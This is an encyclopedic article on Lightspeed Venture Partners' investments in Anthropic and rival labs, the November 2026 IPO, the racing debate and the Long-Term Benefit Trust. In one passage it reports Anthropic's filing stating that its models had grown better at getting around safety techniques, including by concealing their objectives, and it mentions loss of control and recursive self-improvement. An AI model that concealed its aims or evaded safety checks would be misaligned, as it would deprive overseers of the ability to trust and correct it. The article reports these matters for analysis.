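# Lightspeed Venture Partners and the debate over venture money in safety-focused AI labs

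## Lightspeed's stake in Anthropic and its other AI investments

Lightspeed Venture Partners is an American venture capital firm that invests other people's money in young private companies and earns its return when it sells the shares or the companies go public. The firm opened in 2000, was an early backer of Snap, and manages over $40 billion, according to the law firm Davis Polk's notice *Lightspeed $9 billion fundraise across six new funds*. Its best-known AI investment is Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic is a safety-focused lab, meaning an AI developer that gives reducing the dangers of AI as a main reason it exists. Lightspeed led one of Anthropic's large funding rounds in 2025 and co-led another, and it held about $25 billion of the company's stock when Anthropic went public in November 2026.

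Critics of venture funding for safety-focused labs argue that investors who need a large payout push the labs into racing, meaning that they build or release more capable AI sooner than they themselves consider wise given the risks, to keep up with rivals. Lightspeed answers that safety helps Anthropic sell its products. Anthropic points to its legal form and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and elect a majority of its board. Judging the dispute requires knowing first what Lightspeed stands to gain and when.

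### How a venture firm earns its return

Most of the money that a venture firm invests belongs to its limited partners, institutions such as university endowments and charitable foundations. They commit money to a fund, and the firm's own partners choose the companies, charge a yearly fee and keep a share of any profit, usually about a fifth. Dina (2026) explains in *Lightspeed is selling its OpenAI stake to a fund* that a fund usually lasts about ten years, by the end of which the firm must sell its holdings and return the cash. Until it sells, the limited partners can't spend the gains from a rising valuation. Most start-ups in a typical fund return little, so a few very large successes have to make up for the rest.

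Newcomer (2025), a venture capital newsletter, reported that Lightspeed had returned $8 billion to its investors over five years, including more than $3 billion in 2024. Its Anthropic stake was worth about three times that five-year total at the listing. In 2025 Lightspeed raised more than $9 billion, the most in its history. The largest of the new funds, at $3.3 billion, invests in later-stage companies, and Newcomer reported that half of it is for companies already in Lightspeed's portfolio. Some of the new capital came from investors in Japan, Korea, Australia, Scandinavia and Mexico who wanted more exposure to AI.

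Start-ups raise money in lettered funding rounds, starting with Series A, then Series B and so on. In each round, the company issues new shares at a price it negotiates with one or more lead investors, and other investors buy alongside them. The company's "post-money" valuation is that price multiplied by the number of shares after the sale. The stake an investor buys in a round is therefore the amount it paid divided by the post-money valuation. For instance, the buyers in Anthropic's Series E together paid $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion, for about 5.7% of the company.

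### Lightspeed's investments in Anthropic, 2024 to 2026

Few venture firms wanted to invest in Anthropic at first. For its first two years, the company relied on cloud providers such as Google and on wealthy individuals, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *Anthropic上市在即，多家风投账面回报超10倍！* (2026). Lightspeed first invested in 2024. Its portfolio page, *Anthropic*, dates that investment to the Series D and lists three partners on the deal: Ravi Mhatre, who co-founded the firm, Guru Chahal and Sebastian Duesterhoeft. Notice's *Anthropic Report* (2024) lists the round at about $5.5 billion and the valuation at $18.1 billion. Bessemer Venture Partners, another investor, warned in an April 2024 memo that it could lose some or all of its money if Anthropic missed its targets.

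A year later, Anthropic named Lightspeed as the leader of its Series E, in which Bessemer, Fidelity, Menlo Ventures and others also took part. Anthropic (2025) announced that the investment firm ICONIQ led the Series F, with Fidelity and Lightspeed as co-leaders. By the Series H, Lightspeed was no longer a leader or co-leader. Anthropic (2026) named ten firms in those roles and listed Lightspeed among the "significant investors".

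| Round | Date | Size of the whole round | Post-money valuation | Lightspeed's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series D | 2024 | about $5.5 billion | $18.1 billion | First investment |
| Series E | March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Leader |
| Series F | September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | Co-leader |
| Series G | February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | Unconfirmed |
| Series H | May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Significant investor |

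The Series G is the one gap in the record of Lightspeed's investments in Anthropic. Reuters' *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, published by KSL, lists Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and Coatue as leaders of that round and mentions Lightspeed only for the Series E and F. But it also omits Lightspeed's part in the Series H, which Anthropic's announcement confirms, so Lightspeed's absence from the Series G entry is weak evidence that the firm did not invest in that round.

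None of the sums in the table is what Lightspeed itself paid. The technology news outlet The Information estimated, as relayed by 金融界, that Lightspeed had invested over $3 billion in total by November 2026. *Anthropic获老股东加码，红杉资本、光速创投等拟向其IPO再投数十亿美元*, published the same day by the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, gives a total of over $3.5 billion, citing a report it does not name. The two figures are compatible, but the higher one has weaker support. It could also be confused with the size of the Series E, a $3.5 billion round that Lightspeed led but many other investors helped fund. *Lightspeed Closes Record $9 Billion Fund*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, puts Lightspeed's contribution to the Series F at about $1 billion, which would have bought a little over half of one percent of Anthropic at a $183 billion valuation.

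Lightspeed probably invested a large part of its $3 billion or more in Anthropic after the Series E, at much higher prices. The Information put Lightspeed's stake at about 8 times its cost, using a valuation of $1.4 trillion shortly before the listing. An investor who had bought 1% of Anthropic in the Series E for $615 million, and nothing afterwards, would have done much better. The new shares issued in the next three rounds would have reduced that holding to about 0.8%, even ignoring shares issued to staff, but it would be worth about $11 billion at the same valuation, or 18 times its cost. The Information put Menlo Ventures, which had invested about $1 billion in all, at about 21 times. Lightspeed kept buying as Anthropic became expensive, and its return on that later money depends on growth that had not yet happened when it invested.

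### The November 2026 listing and the size of the stake

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company sold them in its initial public offering at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, beating the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June. Cameron (2026) reports in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, which valued the company at $1.27 trillion. They fell to $88.91 the next day. The banks managing the sale exercised an option on extra shares, which brought the offering to about $93.5 billion, and seven technology companies privately bought another $26 billion of stock at the offering price.

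Zinner (2026) calculates in *Anthropic After the IPO*, using the company's prospectus, that existing shareholders received about $2 billion for stock they sold in the offering. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* that each of the seven co-founders sold about $280 million of shares, or about $1.96 billion in total. Lightspeed and other venture firms can therefore have sold very little in the offering, if anything. According to 钛媒体, Lightspeed and four other existing investors, Sequoia, Iconiq, Accel and Altimeter, planned to invest billions of dollars more in Anthropic at the listing.

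Lightspeed's gain was thus still on paper. The listing gave its stake a daily market price, and Lightspeed can sell shares on the public market once any agreed waiting period ends. Matt Murphy, a partner at Menlo Ventures, told CNBC that a venture firm's job "is to get dollars back into foundations and endowments."

News organisations disagree about how much of Anthropic Lightspeed owns. CNBC valued the stake at about $25 billion at the offering price (cited in Dina, 2026, *Anthropic ends its first week worth $1.6tn as VCs count $25bn stakes*). Reuters put it at over 2% of the company (cited in Seyfferth, 2026, *Menlo-Anteil an Anthropic ist laut Reuters 20 Mrd. Dollar wert*). Bloomberg reported less than 2%, and The Information about 1.8%. Only press estimates are available because American rules generally require a company to name only holders of more than 5% in its prospectus, and no venture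 firm owns that much of Anthropic.

Part of the disagreement may come from two ways of counting Anthropic's shares. At $83 a share, a $25 billion stake is about 301 million shares. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares made up 14.6% of the stock, according to 财联社's *Anthropic创纪录IPO* (2026), so Anthropic had about 13.3 billion shares in issue, and Lightspeed's 301 million would be 2.3% of them. The "fully diluted" count adds shares that do not exist yet, mainly employees' options and stock awards. CNBC's fully diluted value of $1.6 trillion, at Friday's price of $88.91, implies about 18 billion shares, and the same holding is 1.7% of that total.

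This would reconcile "over 2%" with "less than 2%", but it doesn't fit well with another Reuters figure. Reuters put Menlo's stake at about 1.5%, worth more than $20 billion, which implies that Anthropic was worth over $1.3 trillion. At the offering price, the 13.3 billion shares in issue were worth only $1.1 trillion. Reuters may have used a higher price from the first day's trading. If it used the fully diluted count instead, a stake of over 2% would have been worth about $30 billion at $83 a share, well above CNBC's figure. It is safest to say that Lightspeed held roughly 2% of Anthropic, worth about $25 billion at the offering price.

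Most of the profit on Lightspeed's Anthropic stake goes to its limited partners, not to the firm's own partners. Some of the shares that news reports attribute to venture firms also sit in special purpose vehicles, which pool money from outside investors to buy stock in a single company. These vehicles let a firm invest more than its main funds could. Newcomer named Lightspeed and Menlo among the firms using them, and reported that Anthropic had cracked down on the vehicles.

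### Stakes in rival labs and in safety companies

Lightspeed also owns stakes in several of Anthropic's competitors, including OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT; xAI, which Elon Musk founded; the French developer Mistral; and two younger American labs, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI.

The OpenAI stake became news in August 2026, when Bloomberg reported that Lightspeed was seeking about $600 million for a continuation fund, a deal the firm calls Project Mercury. A continuation fund lets a venture firm keep managing chosen holdings past the ten-year limit by moving them from its older funds into a new one, with money from an outside buyer. Investors in the older funds can take cash or move their interest into the new one. For Project Mercury, the holdings were to come from two Lightspeed funds and a separately managed account, with OpenAI as the largest asset and Coller Capital as the lead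 buyer.

Dina points out that Lightspeed has a conflict of interest because it sells on behalf of one group of investors and manages the fund that buys. OpenAI was private, so there was no market price to show what was fair. The nearest guide was its March 2026 funding round, which valued it at $852 billion. Coller is an independent buyer with no reason to overpay, which limits the risk of too high a price, but the investors who cash out still need protection against one that is too low. Bloomberg described the Anthropic part of the plan as a new commitment, so Lightspeed was asking investors to fund additional exposure to Anthropic, not selling its existing shares. Anthropic's latest valuation at the time was $965 billion.

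The continuation fund matters to the debate about racing because it reduces the pressure on the venture firm to sell by a deadline. An investor that must sell within ten years has a reason to want fast growth before then. A firm that can move its best holdings into a new fund can wait longer, provided that a buyer will pay a good price in the meantime.

Lightspeed has also backed two AI safety and security start-ups. Goodfire studies the inner workings of neural networks so that developers can understand and correct them, and Virtue AI sells security testing and safeguards to companies that use AI. These stakes give Lightspeed a reason to want more spending on safety but little reason to want slower AI development, since demand for both companies' products should grow as AI spreads.

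Lightspeed profits when Anthropic pulls ahead of OpenAI, unless it has a much larger OpenAI holding outside the $600 million continuation fund. An investor with stakes of similar size in both labs should have less motive for a race between them, because when a customer leaves OpenAI for Anthropic, it gains on one stake and loses on the other. Lightspeed's stakes are so unequal that even if the continuation fund held only OpenAI shares, a 1% rise in Anthropic's shares, worth about $250 million to a holder of $25 billion, would make up for a 40% fall in OpenAI's value.

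The offset is weaker still for the limited partners, because a venture firm's funds have different investors and hold different companies. An endowment whose fund owns Anthropic but not OpenAI gains nothing from OpenAI's success. Even an investor with equal stakes in every lab would gain from faster growth across the industry, so long as the labs did not spend the proceeds competing with each other. Such an investor would have one stronger motive for caution than the owner of a single lab, because a serious accident at any lab could bring regulation or public anger on all of them. Lightspeed would then lose money on Anthropic even if Anthropic were not at fault, so it has a reason to care how OpenAI and xAI behave as well.

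## The argument that investors push safety-focused labs to race

The case against venture funding for safety-focused labs rests on four premises:

1. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, costs very large sums to build.
2. Investors supply those sums because they expect large returns.
3. The returns depend on the lab staying near the frontier and growing its revenue.
4. A lab under that pressure will weaken safety measures that cost it time or sales.

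Critics tend to argue for one or two of these and assume the rest. The first three are fairly well supported, partly by Lightspeed's own writing. Most of the disagreement is over whether commercial pressure weakens safety and, if it does, whether that pressure comes from investors or rival labs.

### The cost of staying at the frontier

Scherer (2026), in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public*, cites nearly $900 billion in spending commitments from the footnotes to Anthropic's financial disclosures, most of them running into the 2030s. Scherer worries mainly that workers and small investors will suffer when the bills come due, but the figure is also relevant to racing. The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion.

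Earlier counts were lower than Scherer's, which used later disclosures. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书* (2026) gives over $530 billion for computing services and leases over the next eight to ten years, including about $114.5 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts the computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. By any of these counts, Anthropic has committed to spend far more than it earns.

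Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that training models is extremely capital-intensive and that public markets are well suited to paying for it, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic：高昂的计算成本是推动IPO的主因，呼吁全球暂缓前沿AI研发* (2026). She added that the company did not want to buy more computing power than it could use effectively.

By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public. Its computing costs had fallen from more than ten times revenue in 2023 to 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026, and in the second quarter it made its first operating profit. It could have paid its immediate bills without another venture round. But Anthropic has to keep growing to honour its long-term contracts with suppliers, even if Lightspeed and every other venture firm sells its shares, so some of the pressure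 to grow now comes from those contracts.

### What investors expect for their money

Few dispute that venture firms want large returns. Lightspeed writes that companies that invest early in safety will deliver "strong returns to investors" as well as a public service. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic says little in the filing about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus to cover them. A prospectus exists to inform buyers of shares, so its emphasis is unsurprising, but Chakravorti argues that no comparable document protects the people who bear the other risks.

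An investor's desire for a return puts pressure on a lab only if the investor can act on it, such as by refusing to join the next funding round or selling its shares. The amount of pressure also depends on what the investor thinks will produce the return. When Lightspeed led Anthropic's Series E, Mhatre, Chahal and Duesterhoeft (2025) wrote in *Lightspeed Announces Lead Investment in Anthropic’s $3.5B Series E Financing* that "the biggest value from AI’s development will be unlocked at the frontier." They warned that unless a leader keeps innovating, its capabilities can quickly become commodities, which earn little because rivals sell them too. They also thought the first company to sell reliable AI agents could redefine whole industries.

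Critics can cite this as a very plain statement that returns depend on staying at the frontier. But wanting to lead does not necessarily mean racing. Mhatre and his co-authors also wrote that businesses would not adopt AI without reliability, interpretability and security, and they did not ask Anthropic in the announcement to release a model before it is ready.

Events in the autumn of 2026 gave better evidence of how investors react when a safety-focused lab loses ground. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to IT之家's *消息称Anthropic拟于IPO前推出新AI模型，应对OpenAI竞争压力* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, some investors said they were reassessing Anthropic's standing as the leading supplier of AI to businesses. In data from Ramp, which manages company expenses, Astra accounted for about 13% of business spending on AI and Anthropic's Claude Fable for about 8%. These figures cover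 only one model from each company, so they don't show the companies' total shares.

Three people told Reuters that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model before its IPO, according to *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). Only days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the whole industry to slow down. According to *Anthropic reportedly weighs a new model, outside safety auditors* (Hsiao, 2026), Anthropic had to show that Claude was still competitive to list at the valuation its bankers had floated, but it also had to show a willingness to go slower than it could to keep its reputation for safety. This is good evidence that prospective shareholders were watching market share, but weaker evidence of racing, since Anthropic was assessing the new model's safety while it decided, and Reuters' sources described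 the motive as competition from OpenAI, not a demand from an investor.

Expectations of growth were nevertheless high. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rose 45% from the previous quarter, but Mowshowitz called that "not good growth".

### Safe Superintelligence and patient money

Safe Superintelligence is a counter-example to the claim that venture investors demand revenue. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started the lab in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They wrote that this business model would keep their work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Investors put in $1 billion in September 2024 and about $2 billion more in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. News coverage of the second round named Lightspeed among the investors, but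 Lightspeed left the company out when it listed its safety-related investments six months later. This stake is therefore less certain than those in Goodfire and Virtue AI.

Venture investors will sometimes wait years for revenue if the potential return looks large enough. They still need the lab to succeed eventually, and a rival that reaches superintelligence first could make their shares worth much less. The founders' plan protects the lab from quarterly sales targets but not from the pressure to reach superintelligence before its rivals.

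Safe Superintelligence still had no product on sale at the end of 2025. Gross had left for Meta, and Sutskever had become chief executive. In an interview that November, Sutskever said the company might release some of its work before development was finished. His two reasons were that development might take a long time and that the public might benefit from seeing powerful AI at work, not that investors were pressing for a release. The company also raised only a small fraction of what Anthropic had, so it has not yet shown that a lab can reach the frontier and stay there without customers.

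### Lightspeed's reply that safety speeds sales

Lightspeed's *AI Safety vs AI Scalability is a False Dichotomy* (2025) answers the claim that commercial pressure weakens safety. Lightspeed argues that large organisations won't use AI for important work unless they trust it: "Capabilities get you in the room. Reliability will get you the contract." A lab that builds safety into its models from the start should therefore win the biggest contracts sooner. If that is right, investors who want revenue should want more spending on safety.

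Lightspeed's main analogy is Rubrik, a data-backup company it invested in. In May 2021 a criminal group attacked Colonial Pipeline, which runs the largest refined-fuel pipeline in the United States. Colonial shut the pipeline down, petrol stations in the southeast ran dry, and the company paid a $4.4 million ransom. Rubrik had already built security into its backup software, while older competitors treated it as an afterthought. Lightspeed writes that Rubrik's customers recovered from such attacks in minutes while others faced weeks of disruption, and that Rubrik's revenue later passed $1 billion.

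The story is plausible, but it doesn't establish that security caused the growth. Lightspeed picked one successful company from its own portfolio and doesn't compare it with similar firms that invested less in security, or with secure products that failed to sell. Lightspeed also says that buyers turned decisively to secure products after a disaster had shown them the harm of going without. It concedes that AI has had no comparable event and urges companies to invest before one happens, but the Rubrik case gives little reason to think that buyers will pay them enough to do so.

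Lightspeed's other main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which reached a revenue run rate of more than $500 million within three months of its research preview. A run rate projects recent revenue over a full year, so this means sales of roughly $42 million a month. Lightspeed explains this growth by saying that businesses "trust it won’t corrupt their codebases," but it offers no customer survey or comparison with rival tools. Programmers may have chosen Claude Code mostly because it wrote better code, which would fit Lightspeed's earlier view that intelligence itself is the product.

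The shift towards Astra a year later suggests that capability matters a lot to buyers. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's weak third quarter partly to its models being less useful in practice than its rivals'. He also mentions problems with how Fable retains customers' data, a concern closer to the kind of trust Lightspeed has in mind. Buyers probably care about both capability and trust, and neither Lightspeed nor its critics have measured how much each matters.

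Lightspeed also cites a US government contract worth up to $200 million, which it attributes to Claude's reliability. The government later turned against Anthropic because the company refused to drop limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

### Reliability for customers and the prevention of catastrophe

If Lightspeed is right that customers pay for safety, they will pay for the safety that protects them. A bank wants a model that doesn't falsify its accounts, because the bank would bear much of the loss. But if someone uses a model to make a biological weapon, or the lab loses control of the model, most of the victims will never have bought anything from the lab. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, and no single customer has much reason to pay to prevent it.

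The two kinds of safety overlap. Lightspeed says businesses need interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), detection of misuse and reliable human control, and each could also help prevent a catastrophe. It also describes loss of control as more than a theoretical danger. The overlap is smallest for measures that work by delay, such as holding back a finished model or pausing the training of a stronger one, because customers get the product later and gain nothing from the wait.

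Anthropic was already selling billions of dollars of AI a month when it warned investors about the technology's dangers. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment (how well their aims match what their developers intend) might decline. It added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe.

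Some of Anthropic's own researchers think the larger safety problem is unsolved. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, saying that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Strong sales therefore can't be good evidence that Anthropic has made the most dangerous systems safe, because customers were buying models that work well enough today and Hubinger was talking about models that don't exist yet.

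### The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped

The best-known example of a weakened safety measure is the February 2026 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling the risks of more capable models. In the first version, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes this as the only commitment in the policy that really bound the company. The 2026 revision, version 3.0, replaced that promise with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against.

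This was a real loss because outsiders can hold a developer to an advance promise to stop, even when stopping is expensive, while a developer that grades its own progress can miss a goal and carry on. Anthropic could still delay in some cases, but it no longer promised to stop regardless of what its competitors were doing.

Anthropic cited competition as its reason, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer paused while others went ahead with weaker safeguards. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for Anthropic to restrict only itself while its rivals pressed on.

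Tech Trenches contrasts the promise with Anthropic's valuation, which was around $4 billion when the company made the promise and had reached $380 billion in the Series G by the month of the revision. The implication is that Anthropic kept its promises while doing so cost it little money. The timing fits that account, but it fits Anthropic's equally well, since competition between labs had become much fiercer in the meantime. No public evidence shows that Lightspeed or any other investor asked for the change or made its investment conditional on it. Investors could have influenced the decision without asking, if Anthropic's leaders expected a pause to drive investors away, but so far this is only an inference.

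Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon also claimed Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. He had done research at both companies over three years, so his account of their priorities deserves some weight. It supports the charge that Anthropic is racing, but doesn't show how much investors contribute to that.

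### The founders' own reasons for competing

Under a rival explanation, investors matter much less. Anthropic's founders may have chosen to compete at the frontier because they believed that only a leading lab could make the industry safer. Investors would then be funding a strategy the founders already had.

The founders have described this strategy consistently. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were outside lawyers to the company, report in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the founders believe safety and commercial success go together, and that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. In the document that sets out Claude's values, Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet", reasoning that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others (quoted in Lansing, *Anthropic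 Wants To Set The Rules*, 2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies copy safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and adopt its practices when they see those practices attracting talented staff. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He argues that the effect is stronger for a leading lab, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission.

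The order of events favours this explanation. Anthropic released Claude to the public before Lightspeed first invested in 2024, so Lightspeed can't have caused that decision.

Even so, investors may influence a lab's strategy, because they choose which plans to fund. Lightspeed put billions into a lab near the frontier because it thought the greatest value lay there. A founder who wanted to build slightly weaker models and study them carefully would have struggled to raise as much. Funding can also make a strategy hard to abandon. Founders who take tens of billions of dollars, hire thousands of people and sign decade-long computing contracts have much more to lose by slowing down if they later decide the frontier is moving too fast.

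### What Anthropic says about slowing down alone

By mid-2026 Anthropic's founders had come to roughly that view. In July, Amodei and several co-founders joined more than 1,200 employees of leading labs in asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if it became necessary (Fortune, 2026). In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that developers must improve their models more slowly. He acknowledged that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom.

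Amodei proposed three steps, but Anthropic committed to taking only one on its own, which was to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The other two, limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies and an agreement with authoritarian states, depend on others. The evaluators can check whether Anthropic keeps its safety promises, but this does not in itself slow progress.

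According to Fudan University, Anthropic argued in June that a pause by a single lab would achieve much less than a coordinated one, and that a lab which carried on while others paused might take the lead. Without global coordination, it wrote in a passage quoted by the Internet Governance Project (2026), companies would face "difficult decisions about safety while under competitive and geopolitical pressures". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back.

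A lab with no shareholders would still face that dilemma if its leaders believed that their influence on safety depended on keeping up. Investors make it worse by increasing what a lab stands to lose by falling behind. Venture firms that fund several labs, as Lightspeed does, also help to pay for the competitors that each lab gives as its reason for not stopping.

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's June proposal was a genuine call to slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

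Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026, gives the doubters some support. The company had to describe its business to prospective shareholders, with legal liability for misleading them. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic tells them that it will take in embedded evaluators but that any further slowing must happen across the industry. He also reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building its successors. He writes that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

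A month earlier, Amodei had written that recursive self-improvement could outrun people's ability to control AI and "must be pursued very carefully, if at all." Companies tend to overstate threats to their business in filings because shareholders can sue over risks left out, which may explain some of the difference in tone. The conflict in substance remains. In his November essay, Amodei looked to legislation to resolve it, with speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement at every frontier lab. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following such rules voluntarily, and that it would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

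## The public benefit corporation and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law allows its directors to weigh safety against profit. Shareholders could otherwise still replace directors who put safety ahead of revenue, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to prevent that.

### What the public benefit form requires

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In its October 2026 filing, Anthropic told investors that it is "required to balance" shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the purpose in its charter. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The original 2021 wording, quoted in Willison (2026), was "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity".

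Directors must therefore consider the mission, but they need not put it first. A board could legally delay a profitable model because of its dangers, and in most cases it could also consider those dangers and release the model anyway. Delaware's corporation statute protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed and had no personal interest in the outcome, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it.

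Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so someone harmed by Claude who owns no stock can't bring this kind of case. In a private company, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares, but in a listed company $2 million of stock is enough. At the offering price, 2% of Anthropic's outstanding shares would have cost about $22 billion, so the listing made many more shareholders eligible to sue. A charity worried about AI safety could now qualify by buying about 24,000 shares, though it would still have to overcome the courts' deference to directors.

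Anthropic acknowledged this weakness when it announced the Trust in 2023, explaining that the public benefit form lets directors weigh the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public, because only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors. To address this, Anthropic set up the Trust as an unusual kind of shareholder.

### How the Trust works

The Trust holds Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove a set number of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic created this class at the close of its Series C in 2023. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the Trust's stock is now a single share with no economic rights and no expiry date.

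The Trust has seats for five voting trustees. Anthropic's board chose the first five, and the trustees have elected their successors since then. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new appointments, but they make the choice themselves. Each trustee serves a one-year term, and the other trustees decide whether to renew it.

An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can go to court if the trustees break its terms. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has a purpose instead of beneficiaries. Morley and colleagues write that Anthropic can enforce the Trust's terms, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. The public again has no such right.

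Trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. The company can refuse if, for example, complying would expose customers' confidential information or the expense would clearly outweigh the benefit. It must also give the Trust advance notice of certain major actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares, according to the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

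The 2024 charter gave the trustees only five calendar days' notice before a transfer of stock carrying at least half the votes, and no veto over it. If they objected to a sale, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them.

The trustees also have no authority over the company's daily management or strategy, according to the October filing described in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). In 2023 Anthropic expected them to focus on extreme risks, for example by ensuring that its leaders had an incentive to test future models for catastrophic dangers rather than prioritize speed to market.

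### From one director to four

The Trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors in 2023, two from July 2024 and three from November 2024. The power to elect a third director came eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion. Without that fundraising, the Trust could not have elected a majority until May 2027.

The trustees were slow to use these rights. They were due to elect their first director in the autumn of 2023, but Anthropic did not announce their choice, Jay Kreps, until May 2024. The board later grew to seven seats, and the Trust could fill four of them. On 14 April 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. He joined Kreps, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, so the Trust's appointees became a majority about 17 months after the Trust gained the right to choose a majority.

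The majority lasted only until May, when Kreps resigned. In early October the seat was still empty, leaving three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi. The chief executive breaks ties on the board, as loops notes, so Dario Amodei could have won a vote against all three of the Trust's directors. The trustees could have restored the majority at any time by filling the seat.

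### How shareholders could change or end the Trust

In 2023, Anthropic's lawyers described three ways to amend the Trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders. They could also agree on one with the board, but only until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a supermajority of shareholders could make a change without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues called this a failsafe that protects shareholders from the trustees. They wrote that the required supermajority would rise over time, but didn't give the figures.

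Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices at AI Lab Watch, argued that the Trust might be powerless for this reason. A few large investors might hold most of the votes and could take away the trustees' powers if the trustees displeased them. Investors might never need to use the failsafe, because trustees who feared it would avoid a confrontation. He also thought Anthropic would have published the details if they had reflected well on the company.

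Stein-Perlman then obtained the charter from the State of Delaware. Stein-Perlman (2024) reports in *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* that shareholders could approve a change to the Trust's rights in either of two ways:

| Period | Share of all general votes | Or separate approval by three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2025 | 75% | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A stock and of the other voting preferred stock |
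| From November 2025 | 85% | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |

Preferred stock is the kind investors bought in the private funding rounds. The 75% and 85% counts excluded the Trust's own stock and any non-voting preferred stock.

Changing the charter also required the consent of at least 75% of the directors. On a board of five, that meant four votes, so once the Trust had elected three directors, at least two of them would have had to agree to any change that weakened the Trust. A board of seven would require six votes, including at least three from the Trust's four directors.

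At an 85% threshold, holders of just over 15% of the votes can block an attempt to end the Trust. Lightspeed held an estimated 2.3% of the shares in issue at the listing, or about 2.7% if Amazon's shares are excluded on the assumption that none of them carried votes. On that basis, Lightspeed would have needed allies with another 82% of the votes to end the Trust, but only a little over 12% to keep it.

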